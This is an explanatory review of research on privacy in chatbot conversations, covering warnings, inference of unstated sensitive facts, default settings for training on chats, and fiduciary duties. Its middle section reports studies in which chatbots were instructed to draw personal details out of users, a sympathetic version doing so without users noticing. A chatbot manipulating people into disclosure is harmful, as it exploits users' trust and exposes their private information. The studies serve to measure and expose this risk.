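AI could answer people's questions about privacy policies so that they don't have to read them. Tao and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both have AI features that help people search or understand the companies' privacy documents. If the person with the headaches asked such a tool whether anyone will read their message, it could answer in seconds. But few people will think to ask, and the company that wants the data also controls the tool.

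An independent tool could alert users to privacy risks without being asked. Kalvakuntla, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant*, built one that splits a policy into clauses and uses a language model to label each clause by subject, such as sharing or retention. It then gives the policy a risk score from 0 to 100, which can never fall when the tool finds another harmful practice. A browser extension can show a warning, with the relevant clause, when the user is about to enter sensitive information.

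The system scored 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, compared with 0.68 for ordinary AI summaries and 0.58 for a system based on fixed rules. The software can sort clauses fairly well, but it still makes many mistakes and could miss the clause about human review.

Kalvakuntla and colleagues also report that people using the assistant understood policies better and made choices closer to the preferences they had stated beforehand. They don't say how many people took part or how large the improvements were, so this is closer to a demonstration than a test of behaviour. A convincing test would follow people using real services over several months and record whether they changed settings, switched companies or withheld details. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants ignored a plain warning box, and there is no obvious reason why people would follow the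 same warning if a language model wrote it.

The more ambitious idea is software that makes the choices for the user. Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, discussed an imaginary assistant like this with 11 experts and 26 potential users, whom they recruited through a Dutch law faculty. Participants liked the prospect of saving time and avoiding manipulative consent screens. The users also wanted to approve the assistant's decisions, override them and receive regular reports on what it did.

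Those conditions are sensible, but they would bring back much of the work the assistant was supposed to remove. People who approve every decision without reading it would be consenting much as they do when they click "I agree". Kyi and colleagues add that software has to collect a lot of information about people to predict their privacy preferences. To predict that someone wants to keep an illness from their wife, the assistant would need information about both the illness and the marriage, and its provider would then hold that information.

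## Whether warnings work inside a chatbot conversation

A warning in the chat window can reach people while they are deciding what to say, but their reasons for saying it may outweigh the warning.

### Why people confide in a chatbot

People confide in chatbots partly because they don't expect a chatbot to think less of them. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people revealed more to an agent they believed was a computer. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, distance, stigma and a shortage of therapists among the reasons people take their troubles to general-purpose chatbots.

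Sympathetic replies from a chatbot encourage people to keep confiding in it. In research that Wang, Keedy and colleagues review, this was true even of people who were otherwise careful about privacy. A conversation also builds in small steps. If someone mentions a headache, the chatbot may ask how long it has lasted and whether they have been under stress, and each answer seems a natural reply to the last question.

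People often have to reveal something about themselves to get a useful answer. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled Americans who use assistants such as ChatGPT or have cut back on them. Participants tended to describe their needs without naming a diagnosis, but someone who asks for wheelchair-accessible date ideas still reveals a disability. They may not see this as disclosure, and if a warning persuades them to leave it out, the assistant may suggest restaurants they can't enter.

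### What users believe happens to their chats

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. The researchers didn't mention privacy when recruiting, to avoid attracting people already worried about it. Only 7 per cent had opted out of having their data used for training. Many misunderstood what opting out and deletion do, and thought a company could remove what a model had already learned from their data. Methods for removing single items from a large model were still unreliable, so in practice a company would have to retrain the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do for each request.

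In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a larger survey, Grosse and Ebert (2025) questioned 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. Here too, many people (about 54 per cent) did not know that companies could use their chats to improve a model, and 76.5 per cent were unsure whether they could opt out. The survey dates from June and July 2024, so awareness may have grown since.

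Of the 763 people who used chatbots in their leisure time, 37 per cent said they never entered sensitive information, while 26 per cent said they entered it and never edited any out. Grosse and Ebert suspect that some people don't notice when they reveal sensitive information. In their example, a user who asks what to do about their depression may think of this as a question rather than a disclosure.

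People can't take account of records they don't know about. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 entries in the ChatGPT memories of 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of the entries without the user asking, and 35 per cent of the users had entries containing health information.

People still seem to care about privacy. Tran and colleagues, whose respondents mostly rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, conclude that $200 in value would not persuade users to give AI agents unrestricted access to their data. The mistaken beliefs are a good argument for warnings, because one sentence could tell people that deleting a chat doesn't remove it from a model already trained on it. But some of the people Malki and colleagues surveyed were cynical about privacy or overwhelmed by the technology, and more information might not influence them.

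### Chatbots that try to draw people out

A chatbot's manner affects both how much people reveal and whether they notice. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions:

- **Ordinary.** The chatbot simply talked with the user.
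- **Direct.** It asked for personal information at every turn.
- **Helpful first.** It answered the user's question and then asked for personal information.
- **Sympathetic.** It did the same, but also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured the user of confidentiality.

Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data. Software counted the personal details in each conversation.

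The ordinary chatbots obtained almost no personal information from most people. The direct and helpful-first versions obtained the most, but their users thought the chatbot asked for too much and rated it as a greater privacy risk. Users showed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct version and a fifth of those with the helpful-first one. One person said the conversation felt like an interrogation.

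The sympathetic version obtained less information than the direct and helpful-first versions but significantly more than the ordinary one. Nobody reported discomfort with it, and people trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot. They also seem to have told it the truth. Of the 40 participants who the researchers could confirm had given false details, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful-first version and only four to the sympathetic one.

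Zhan and colleagues also tried asking for personal details on a form before the chat, in return for a more personalised conversation. Only 24 per cent of people gave any, compared with more than 90 per cent of those who used a chatbot instructed to ask for them. A form makes it obvious that there is a decision to make, which is easier to miss when the same request comes up as the next question in a conversation.

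The researchers wrote the instructions to extract information, so the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude behaves like this. People most often gave away mild details, such as their age, hobbies and country. The result for the ordinary chatbots is somewhat reassuring, although paid participants without a real problem had little reason to confide. But a company could train its chatbot to be warm and curious because users enjoy it, and get some of the same effect without anyone intending to collect more information.

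A smaller experiment with 84 people suggests the same conclusion. In *Power of Words* (2025), Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that users did not notice a chatbot's covert attempts to obtain particular facts, and rated it as more empathetic and trustworthy. Many assumed it needed the information to help them.

People's unease therefore protects them mainly from clumsy questions. A warning could add more protection when the chatbot is sympathetic, but it would have to persuade someone who feels perfectly comfortable.

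### Warnings before the message goes out

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a warning panel for a copy of ChatGPT. When the user presses send, the panel holds the message back if it contains personal details such as names, phone numbers or dates of birth. It highlights each detail and offers to remove it or replace it with a false one. It can also make addresses and birth dates vaguer, and it links to the settings for training and memory.

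Ten computer science students used the copy for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a lease. In this staged test, the researchers supplied the documents but encouraged the students to treat the data as real or as their own. In the first session, without the panel, eight students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and nobody looked for the privacy settings. In the second, with the panel, eight students removed at least some of the flagged details, and five used one of the settings. One student said they wouldn't normally bother, but the panel made it easy.

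The students also came to depend on the panel. Four noticed or suspected that it had not flagged some sensitive details, such as a bank account number, and did nothing about them. Another stopped removing details after opting out of training and turning memory off, because they trusted the company's promise. Brandimarte's experiments on control would predict this behavior. One student intended to opt out of training but left it turned on after reading the explanation, which followed ChatGPT's own wording.

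The study had only ten students, all of whom saw the panel in their second session, so it can't establish how often such a panel would work. The panel was also designed to ignore health and financial details. The headache message contains no names or numbers of the kind the panel detects, so it would have triggered no warning.

In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo used the same panel, again with ten students, and asked for their views on privacy before the sessions and at least a week afterwards. Earlier experiments have shown that what people say about privacy is a poor guide to what they reveal.

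*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) studied something closer to real disclosure. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about their own use of AI in job interviews, including use they had hidden. Afterwards, one group could edit the transcript freely. A second group could also edit it, but software highlighted identifying details and offered to replace them or make them vaguer. A control group could not edit anything.

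The highlighted suggestions cut identifying details by 41.2 per cent. Free editing increased them by 2.6 per cent, because people mostly corrected typing errors or changed things unrelated to privacy, and some added further explanation. Yet the groups felt similarly in control of their privacy. Answers edited with the suggestions remained about as relevant and clear as those of the other groups, so they lost little of their usefulness to the researchers.

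People who had revealed the most identifying details removed a smaller share of them. The quarter with the fewest, about 3.5 each, removed 62 per cent, while the quarter with the most, about 13 each, removed 36 per cent. The researchers also asked everyone who had been able to edit their transcripts whether they could keep the unedited versions as well as the edited ones, and all of them agreed. These participants may have trusted the university, or edited mainly because the software suggested it.

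Li and colleagues deliberately kept warnings out of the interview itself, so their result concerns correcting a disclosure after making it. That could still be useful in a chatbot; ChatGPT could answer the headache message as written and then offer a cleaned copy for training and human review. No trial has yet followed people through their own conversations, on a service they already use, with a warning appearing as they type.

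### What a message reveals without stating it

Tools like these look for particular words, but a model can also infer facts that the writer never stated. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can anticipate such inferences. They showed 240 American adults short texts that each gave away one fact about the writer, such as age, occupation or place of birth, and asked which facts a model could infer. Participants identified the right fact 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for random guessing.

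The researchers then told participants which fact was at risk and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28 per cent of the rewrites succeeded. In one text, the writer said that people respected them more for driving them around, and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which left the clue in place. Participants usually rephrased the sentence like this, but it was the least effective method. Making the clue more general or ambiguous worked much better.

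Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, did worse than the participants. Its success rate was at most 24 per cent, even on the texts where it found something to remove. Its designers built it to catch explicit details, so this is a hard test for it. ChatGPT's success rate was 50 per cent, but users would have to send it the text they wanted to disguise.

Those texts were short and synthetic, and nobody was writing about their own life. A conversation about someone's troubles gives a model far more information to draw on. To measure how much a model can infer from such a conversation, Wang, Keedy and colleagues took 240 profiles from a national US health survey, divided equally among people in low, moderate and serious distress. One language model played each person in a conversation with a chatbot, instructed to treat personal information as private by default. A second model played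 the chatbot without seeing the profile. The researchers then gave a model only the transcript and asked it to infer 21 facts about the person, with up to three guesses at each.

The model guessed about nine facts per conversation. Its first guess was correct for 33 per cent of the average profile, or about seven facts, and at least one of its three guesses was correct for 41 per cent. By the looser measure, 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive mental-health facts, and 108 exposed all six.

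The figure of 239 is less impressive than it sounds because one of the six facts, the person's level of distress, has only three possible values, so three guesses are bound to include the right one. On the stricter measure, which counts only the first guess, the model was still right about the person's past or present mental-health conditions in about 92 per cent of conversations.

The invented conversations differ from real ones in ways that affect these numbers. Wang, Keedy and colleagues compared them with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The average number of facts that came up was almost the same, at 9.0 and 9.1, but the facts themselves were different:

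| Fact | Came up in synthetic chats | Came up in real counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-health conditions | 98% | 58% |
| How severe the depression is | 86% | 27% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |
| Education | 28% | 60% |

The study therefore probably overstates how much a chat reveals about mental health and understates how much it reveals about who the person is. The comparison is also imperfect because people may speak differently to a counsellor than to a chatbot. The model playing each person had the whole profile in its instructions and may have given hints that a real person would not. The count also includes facts the simulated person stated outright, so it doesn't measure inference alone. It is reasonable to conclude that one conversation can reveal much more than its writer intends, but not that exactly a third of anyone's profile is at risk.

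People revealed more in longer conversations, but length accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how much they revealed in the synthetic chats and 6 per cent in the real sessions. A warning shown only after half an hour of conversation would often come too late.

### Describing the risk before the user speaks

No company can tell users in advance what a conversation will reveal, because they haven't written it yet. A company could warn that its software may infer things they haven't mentioned, but that is true of almost any conversation and gives them nothing to act on. It might be better to show an example before a first chat about health, such as a few invented messages about bad sleep beside the diagnosis a model inferred from them. People would then understand the kind of risk they were taking, though not what their own messages would reveal.

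Even a specific warning might leave many people unmoved. After Wang, Taft and colleagues revealed what a model could infer from each text, 28 per cent of participants said they were not at all concerned about any of the four texts they saw. They might have cared more if the texts had been their own.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues propose moving the notice into the conversation. The chatbot could warn users when several harmless remarks together point to something sensitive, or end with a summary of what the chat has revealed, separating what the person said from what a model could infer. Users could then reconsider what they had shared. This is the most promising answer to the problem of timing, but to warn someone that their messages suggest depression, the software first has to infer that they may be depressed. That inference creates a new sensitive record unless the software discards the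 result at once.

Running the software on the user's own device would avoid this. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' panel ran in the browser, so it could check a message before anything left the computer. But the panel only had to recognise names, numbers and similar items in documents the researchers had prepared. Inferring an illness from remarks about sleep and work takes a much more capable model. It is also unclear how a frightened person who had only asked how to sleep better would react to a list of conditions they might have.

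### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

Some laws require companion chatbots, which maintain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, to remind users that they are not talking to a person. There seems to be little direct evidence that these reminders make people more careful about what they reveal, whatever effect the reminders have on emotional attachment.

The indirect evidence is discouraging. Everyone in Zhan and colleagues' trial had used chatbots before and knew they were talking to one, yet the sympathetic version still got them to reveal personal information. A few objected to personal questions from something that was "just an AI", so knowing it is a machine helps some people resist. But if others confide in a chatbot because a machine won't judge them, reminding them that it is a machine could lead them to disclose more.

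The interviews by Taheri and colleagues suggest that "this company keeps what you write, and its staff may read it" would be a better reminder than "you are talking to an AI." Participants thought of the assistant both as a listener that doesn't judge and as a company that holds data. Whether they told it more or less than they would tell another person depended on which they had in mind. "You are talking to an AI" draws attention to the listener rather than the company.

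A 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, cited by Taheri and colleagues, shows how much it can matter who receives sensitive information. Sixty per cent of respondents said they would prefer an AI tool to a human for reading sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17 per cent of disabled respondents said they would prefer the tool if a technology company received the images. These are stated preferences, and people who had just received a confusing letter from their bank might choose differently.

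### The cost of a warning that works

If a warning works, some people will say less and a few will end the conversation. That is good if someone was about to paste a colleague's medical file into the chatbot, but it may be bad for someone who is thinking of suicide, has told nobody and cannot afford a therapist. Nobody seems to have measured how many people in distress stop looking for help after a privacy warning, and Wang, Keedy and colleagues leave open whether people would use a chatbot differently if they knew what it could infer. Marreiros and colleagues found that people disclose less after merely reading about privacy, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that warnings put people in distress off seeking help.

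Warnings may also harm some people more than others. In the synthetic conversations, simulated people in serious distress exposed no more of their profiles than those in mild distress. If that holds for real users, a warning would prevent about the same amount of exposure in both groups, but people in serious distress would lose more if it scared them away. Wang, Keedy and colleagues point out that exposure may also harm them more, through stigma or discrimination, so simply not warning them wouldn't be safe.

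Redaction can protect only the details a chatbot doesn't need. If the person with the headaches had typed their wife's name, they could remove it and get the same advice. The students in Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' study did this, keeping what they thought the task required and removing the rest. But the three weeks of pain and the fear are sensitive too, and a chatbot that doesn't know about them may not tell the person to see a doctor soon.

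The people Taheri and colleagues interviewed seem to have seen this difficulty. When the researchers suggested a switch for individual messages, four of the eight participants who discussed it rejected it. Participants preferred to control how long the company kept information about their disability, who could see it and which conversations it could appear in. They could make these choices once, at a calmer moment.

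## Protective defaults

Warnings protect only people who notice and act on them. A default, the setting that applies if the user does nothing, also covers people who never open a policy or a settings page. If the law barred chatbot companies from training on a user's chats unless the user turned that setting on, the person with the headaches could type their message without reading anything and still keep it out of the next model. Anyone who wanted to contribute their chats could switch training on. Advocates therefore argue that such defaults protect most people without taking the choice away from anyone.

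The best-known evidence comes from pensions. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) cites a study of American employers that enrolled new staff in a retirement savings plan unless they declined. More than 85 per cent of new staff took part, nearly double the earlier share. People also tend to keep default privacy settings, which usually favours the company. *Reconsidering Privacy Choices* (Kormylo and Adjerid) cites research on a programme that lets people refuse targeted advertising. Americans used it for only 0.23 per cent of the ads they saw.

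### Why people keep the preset option

The simplest reason is that changing a setting takes time and effort, and people may get it wrong. Willis describes a study in which well-educated internet users who worried about privacy tried to stop websites from tracking them. None managed it to the extent they wanted, though most thought they had succeeded. Some switched on "Tracking Protection" in Internet Explorer 9 without realising that they also had to list the websites to block.

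Some people also treat a default as advice. In a survey of employees who had kept their employer's default retirement plan, 20 per cent said they did so partly because they believed the employer had endorsed it. A chatbot user might similarly assume that the company has chosen sensible settings for them.

Loss aversion adds to this, because people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain and tend to measure both from their present position. Turning training on means giving up some privacy for a vague benefit. But when training is already on, turning it off can also feel like a loss, and Gemini users who turn it off do lose their saved history.

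### What happened when researchers changed a tick box

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 members of an online panel whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. When people had to tick a box to say yes, 48.2 per cent agreed, compared with 96.3 per cent when they had to tick a box to say no.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of the default, because the wording also changed, from "Notify me" to "Do NOT notify me". When the researchers kept each wording but ticked the box in advance, 73.8 and 69.2 per cent agreed, respectively. A second experiment, with 235 people and yes/no buttons, measured the two effects separately. Preselecting the refusal lowered agreement by about 30 percentage points, and the negative wording lowered it by 15 to 20.

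*Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023), a much larger repeat of the second experiment, found no overall default effect among 1,920 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 61 per cent agreed to hear about more surveys whichever answer the researchers had preselected. The wording had a large effect, with 91.7 per cent agreeing under the positive version and 28.9 per cent under the negative one. The default did affect the same participants' answers to a question about organ donation. When enrolment was the default, 73.5 per cent chose to be donors, against 62.5 per cent when it was not. The original organ donation study had found a wider gap, with 82 and 42 per cent.

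One likely explanation is that people who do online tasks for money already know whether they want more surveys. Willis says that defaults have less influence on people with clear preferences. She cites an experiment in which putting part of low-income people's tax refunds into savings by default did not make them save more, probably because they had already decided how to spend the money. Few chatbot users are likely to have such firm preferences about their training setting, so a default should influence many of them, though perhaps by less than the 2002 figures suggest. The repeat also shows the danger of requiring a particular default while letting the company choose the wording.

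### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple introduced a protective default on a huge scale. Until April 2021, iPhone apps could use an advertising identifier to track people across other companies' apps, unless the user had turned this off. Since then, Apple has withheld the identifier until the user agrees in a standard prompt with buttons to allow or refuse tracking.

*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) measured the result using records from a company that buys mobile advertising. In the United States, the share of ads on Apple devices that went to trackable users fell from 73 to 18 per cent. Advertisers paid 51 per cent more to reach trackable users, so the researchers estimate that apps lost about 21 per cent of their advertising revenue from American Apple users.

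Many people still said yes when an app asked them. The figures for 31 March 2022 show how a fairly high rate of agreement can leave few users trackable:

93% adults × 54% who had not blocked all requests × 93% whom apps asked × 36% who agreed = about 17% trackable

Other estimates of the share who agree range from 4 to 50 per cent. Soon after the launch, the analytics firm Flurry found that 4 per cent agreed in the US and 12 per cent worldwide, according to IAPP's *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT*. Another firm, Adjust, found 16 per cent in May 2021 and 25 per cent in its 2022 report, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* gives 35 per cent for the second quarter of 2025, and the firm put the share at 38 per cent in early 2026. Its rival AppsFlyer announced about 50 per cent in April 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Data*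 (2025).

Some of this spread reflects a real rise over time, but the firms also count different people. Rosenfelder, in *Redefining ATT opt-in measurement*, explains that AppsFlyer's figure is 40 per cent among people who see the prompt and 30 per cent if it includes those whom apps cannot ask, such as children. More people agreed when the prompt came after they had used the app for a while (about 45 per cent) than when it came at the start (36 per cent). The average also depends on the mix of apps and countries. In Adjust's 2025 figures, half of the people asked by sports games agreed, compared with 14 per cent of those asked by education apps. The rate was 50 per cent in Brazil and 27 per cent in Australia.

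Apple's default stayed in place for many people even though the apps wanted them to change it. An app can choose when to show the prompt and what purposes to list, but it cannot redesign the buttons or ask again after a refusal, and it gets the identifier only if the person agrees. The change isn't a pure test of defaults, because Apple also had apps ask people directly about tracking for the first time. It also didn't end tracking. Kraft and colleagues cite a British study in which many apps could still collect other information about the device and use it to recognise the owner.

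### How banks got round an opt-in rule

A chatbot company would both want the data and design the screen that asks for it. Willis argues that defaults often fail in these circumstances. Her main example is the American rule on bank overdrafts.

Banks used to let customers spend more than they had with a debit card and then charge a fee, on average about $27. Since 2010, a bank has needed the customer's agreement before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card purchases. If the customer does nothing, the bank may refuse the payment but cannot charge an overdraft fee. Regulators anticipated evasion, so they required a separate notice, active agreement, and the same account terms for people who refused.

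Many of the people the rule was meant to protect still agreed to the fees. At one large bank, 53 per cent of customers who overdrew at least ten times a year had agreed within months, compared with 21 per cent of those who overdrew fewer than four times. By 2012, more than half of new account holders at some large banks had agreed. Community banks that offered overdraft coverage reported agreement on 60 per cent of all accounts. Willis warns that the data vary widely between sources, but by one estimate banks' total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15 per cent.

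The banks had weakened each of the reasons people keep a default. They made agreeing almost effortless, with prepaid reply cards and a button on the cash machine. Some blocked online banking until the customer clicked yes or no, so that refusing took as much effort as agreeing. Others turned loss aversion against the default with slogans such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". They also kept asking, and in one survey almost half of those who had agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

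The surveys suggest that many customers who agreed to overdraft coverage misunderstood it. Sixty per cent of those who agreed wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but there was no such fee. In 2012, more than half of the people who had paid one of these overdraft fees in the past year did not believe they had agreed to the coverage.

In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued TCF National Bank, alleging that about 66 per cent of its customers had opted in by mid-2014, more than triple the rate at other banks. In TCF's own tests, the rate more than doubled when staff asked customers to opt in while they were agreeing to the compulsory terms of a new account. Staff also phoned existing customers and asked whether they wanted their card "to continue to work as it does today". Branch managers could earn bonuses of up to $7,000. TCF later agreed to pay $25 million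 in restitution, according to CFPB's *TCF National Bank*.

The comparison with other banks also supports defaults. If TCF's opt-in rate was more than triple theirs, fewer than 22 per cent of their customers had opted in, so most customers kept the default where banks pushed less. Willis's evidence shows that a determined company can undo a default, but some companies will not think it worth the trouble.

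Willis expects defaults to fail when a company opposes them and can reach the people who decide, when the choice is confusing, and when people are unsure what they want. Training on chats fits these conditions closely. Companies want the data and can ask for it whenever someone opens the chatbot. Users often misunderstand what training involves. In *Why Not Privacy by Default?*, Willis notes that most consumers oppose being tracked online but also want many of the benefits, and many chatbot users probably feel a similar conflict.

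### Anthropic's 2025 change

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on users' chats by default. Existing users of Claude saw a window headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", with a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print, a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude", which Anthropic had already set to on. Users could postpone the decision until 8 October, a deadline Anthropic had extended from 28 September. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The change covered new chats and old ones that users reopened.

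Anthropic told people before it changed their setting, rather than quietly amending its privacy policy, and they could reverse the choice later. But the window combined two decisions. A person who pressed "Accept" to get back to their conversation accepted the new terms and also agreed to training, perhaps without noticing the switch. TCF's tests suggest this combination could have a large effect, although nobody has accused Anthropic of the kind of deception alleged in the bank's case. The label also presented training as a way to help and did not mention giving anything up. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many people left the switch on.

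Under an opt-in rule, Anthropic could have made the same announcement and appeal for help. But it would have had to ask about training separately, with the switch initially off, and pressing "Accept" would have accepted only the terms. Someone who closed the window without reading it would have kept their chats out of training.

### One million users

A rough calculation shows how much the method of asking for consent could matter. If a chatbot has one million users and each has ten chats a month, the monthly total is ten million chats. There seem to be no published rates of agreement to chat training under an opt-in rule, so this example uses the rates from Apple's prompt and from TCF.

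| Rule | Assumed share of users included | Where the rate comes from | Chats available for training each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 93% | Malki and colleagues' British survey, in which 7% had opted out | 9.3 million |
| Neutral opt-in | 38% | Apple's prompt, early 2026 | 3.8 million |
| Heavily promoted opt-in | 66% | TCF customers, mid-2014 | 6.6 million |

A neutral opt-in would keep 5.5 million more chats a month out of training than an opt-out would. Heavy promotion would cut that difference by about half, to 2.7 million.

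The borrowed rates could be very inaccurate. People may object less to training than to tracking across apps, or they may object more because chats are so personal. If the rate at TCF's competitors were used as the neutral rate, the figure would be below 2.2 million.

The share of users who opt in can also understate the share of chats used for training. Suppose that the most active 100,000 people write half of all messages, and that the company promotes training only to them. If 66 per cent of them agree and 38 per cent of everyone else does, the company can say that just 41 per cent of its users have opted in, yet train on 5.2 million chats, 52 per cent of the total. Banks had the same reason to focus on customers who often overdrew. The people who talk to a chatbot most may also be those who have told it the most about themselves.

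### Article 25 and browser signals

European law already requires some protective defaults. Under Article 25 of the GDPR, a company must ensure that by default it processes only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them.

Article 25 gives regulators an argument against training by default but doesn't clearly forbid it, because companies state their own purposes for using data. Training isn't necessary to answer a question about headaches, but a company can argue that improving the model is a separate purpose and that it needs the chats for that. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, but that ruling doesn't help where a company relies on legitimate interests instead, as Google does for typed Gemini chats.

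Another approach is to let someone other than the company control the setting, as Apple did. Signals such as Global Privacy Control put the setting in the browser, but a browser cannot make a website comply. When Microsoft announced in 2012 that the next Internet Explorer would send a Do Not Track signal by default, advertising companies promptly said they would ignore it. Apple's default was stronger because Apple could withhold the identifier itself. A browser cannot do the same with the headache message, because OpenAI needs the message to reply.

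Such signals therefore need legal force. California requires companies to honour Global Privacy Control, and from January 2027 will also require browsers to offer an opt-out signal, which answers the complaint that popular browsers lack one. The signal opts users out of the sale or sharing of their personal data, but it does not stop a chatbot company from training its own models on their chats. A legislature could extend the signal to training, though Willis points out that websites can still press users to make an exception, or offer them something in return for one.

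### Rules that keep a default in place

A default for chat training would need supporting rules on how companies ask for permission. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law written for three American advocacy groups, includes some. A company would need affirmative consent, of the kind the BetterHelp order requires, before training on an adult's chats. The option to refuse would have to be at least as prominent as the one to agree and take no more steps, a test Anthropic's 2025 window would have failed.

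Equal buttons don't help much if the question comes back every week. The bill's definition of affirmative consent sets no limit on repeated requests, which is a serious gap because many bank customers agreed in order to stop the marketing. Apple's rule is a good model. After a refusal, the company could leave the switch in the settings for anyone who changes their mind, but it could not raise the subject again. A new feature would be an obvious excuse to ask again, so the law would have to specify whether that counts as a new question.

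Refusing training must also not make the service worse. The bill would stop companies from denying service, charging more or providing lower quality to people who refuse. Christakis recommends more specifically that users keep their full chat history with training off, and that the choice should not affect how long the company stores their data. Somebody has to check that companies comply, because the overdraft rule already required equal account terms, yet Willis found banks giving customers who agreed an extra day to cover a shortfall.

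The ban on different prices rules out discounts that some people would gladly take, but those discounts would most tempt people with the least money. The person with the headaches might agree to almost anything that kept the chatbot free.

American constitutional law may also limit the rules. Willis doubts that regulators could ban persuasive marketing against a default, since the First Amendment requires them to show that a restriction on commercial speech directly serves an important aim and goes no further than necessary. Winters and colleagues say they drafted their bill to survive such challenges. A rule about the size of two buttons is probably easier to defend than one about what a company may say in favour of training. Willis adds that a default that is hard enough to leave is in effect a ban, and removes the freedom of choice that made the default attractive.

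Another way to protect a default is to make consent less valuable to the company. The Credit CARD Act required customers to opt in to over-limit fees and also capped those fees at about $35 a month. Card issuers had the same access to their customers as banks did, but most decided the remaining fees weren't worth a campaign to get consent. A chatbot company would likewise have less reason to press people for permission if the law limited what it could do with their chats after they agreed.

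## Duties of loyalty and confidentiality

Doctors and lawyers need to hear secrets to do their work, and the law limits what they may do with those secrets even if the patient or client never reads a form. Both are fiduciaries, so within that relationship they must put the patient's or client's interests ahead of their own. Several legal scholars want companies such as OpenAI to owe similar duties to the people who confide in their assistants. Such duties could restrict what a company does with a message about a headache, even after the user has clicked "Accept".

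### What a fiduciary owes

Patients depend on their doctors and usually can't check the advice they get. Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) describes a dishonest doctor who talks a patient into costly treatments that do no good. The patient doesn't know enough to notice, so a contract would offer little protection. Patients also have to reveal embarrassing or damaging facts to get help, and a disloyal doctor could use those facts against them.

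In 1928 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that fiduciaries must meet a standard stricter than "the morals of the market place". Solove quotes him in a post for TeachPrivacy, his training company, and points out that courts have never kept a closed list of fiduciary relationships. They can recognise new ones where one side places great trust in the other and is vulnerable to it.

Fiduciaries commonly owe duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. Privilege is a separate rule about evidence.

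| Rule | What it requires | Applied to the headache message |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable skill and attention | The answer should explain when a headache needs urgent treatment |
| Duty of loyalty | Not using the person's data or trust against their interests | The company could not exploit the person's fear to sell them a useless remedy |
| Duty of confidentiality | Not revealing what the person told in confidence | The company could not pass the message to an insurer |
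| Privilege | Keeping certain confidential communications out of court evidence | An opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain the message |

The duties of loyalty and confidentiality bind the adviser, while privilege limits what a court can demand. A doctor who gossips about a patient breaks the duty of confidentiality, but one who hands over records under a court order usually does not. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* points out that the main US health privacy law allows court-ordered disclosures.

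### From Balkin to a duty of loyalty

The Canadian scholar Ian Kerr suggested in 2001 that some online services had all the features of a fiduciary, and Solove made a similar argument in 2004. The best-known version is by Jack Balkin of Yale Law School, who argued in 2016 that companies such as Facebook and Google are "information fiduciaries" because they hold a great deal of information about their users, who depend on them and cannot see what they do with it. He concluded that they should not use the information in ways that harm those users.

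Balkin also hoped to solve a constitutional problem, which is that American companies often defend their use of data as free speech. A lawyer who leaks a client's secrets can't easily use that defense. Balkin argued that the First Amendment permits somewhat more regulation of information fiduciaries than of other businesses, because of their special power over the people they serve.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a more demanding duty in a 2021 article, which Solove quotes. Companies would have to act in the best interests of the people who trust them, and could not process data or design products in ways that conflict with those interests. The duty would extend only as far as the person's exposure. OpenAI would not have to manage the finances of the person with the headaches, but it could not exploit what they had said about being short of money. Because the duty covers design,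 it could also apply to a chatbot designed to get people to tell it more than they need to.

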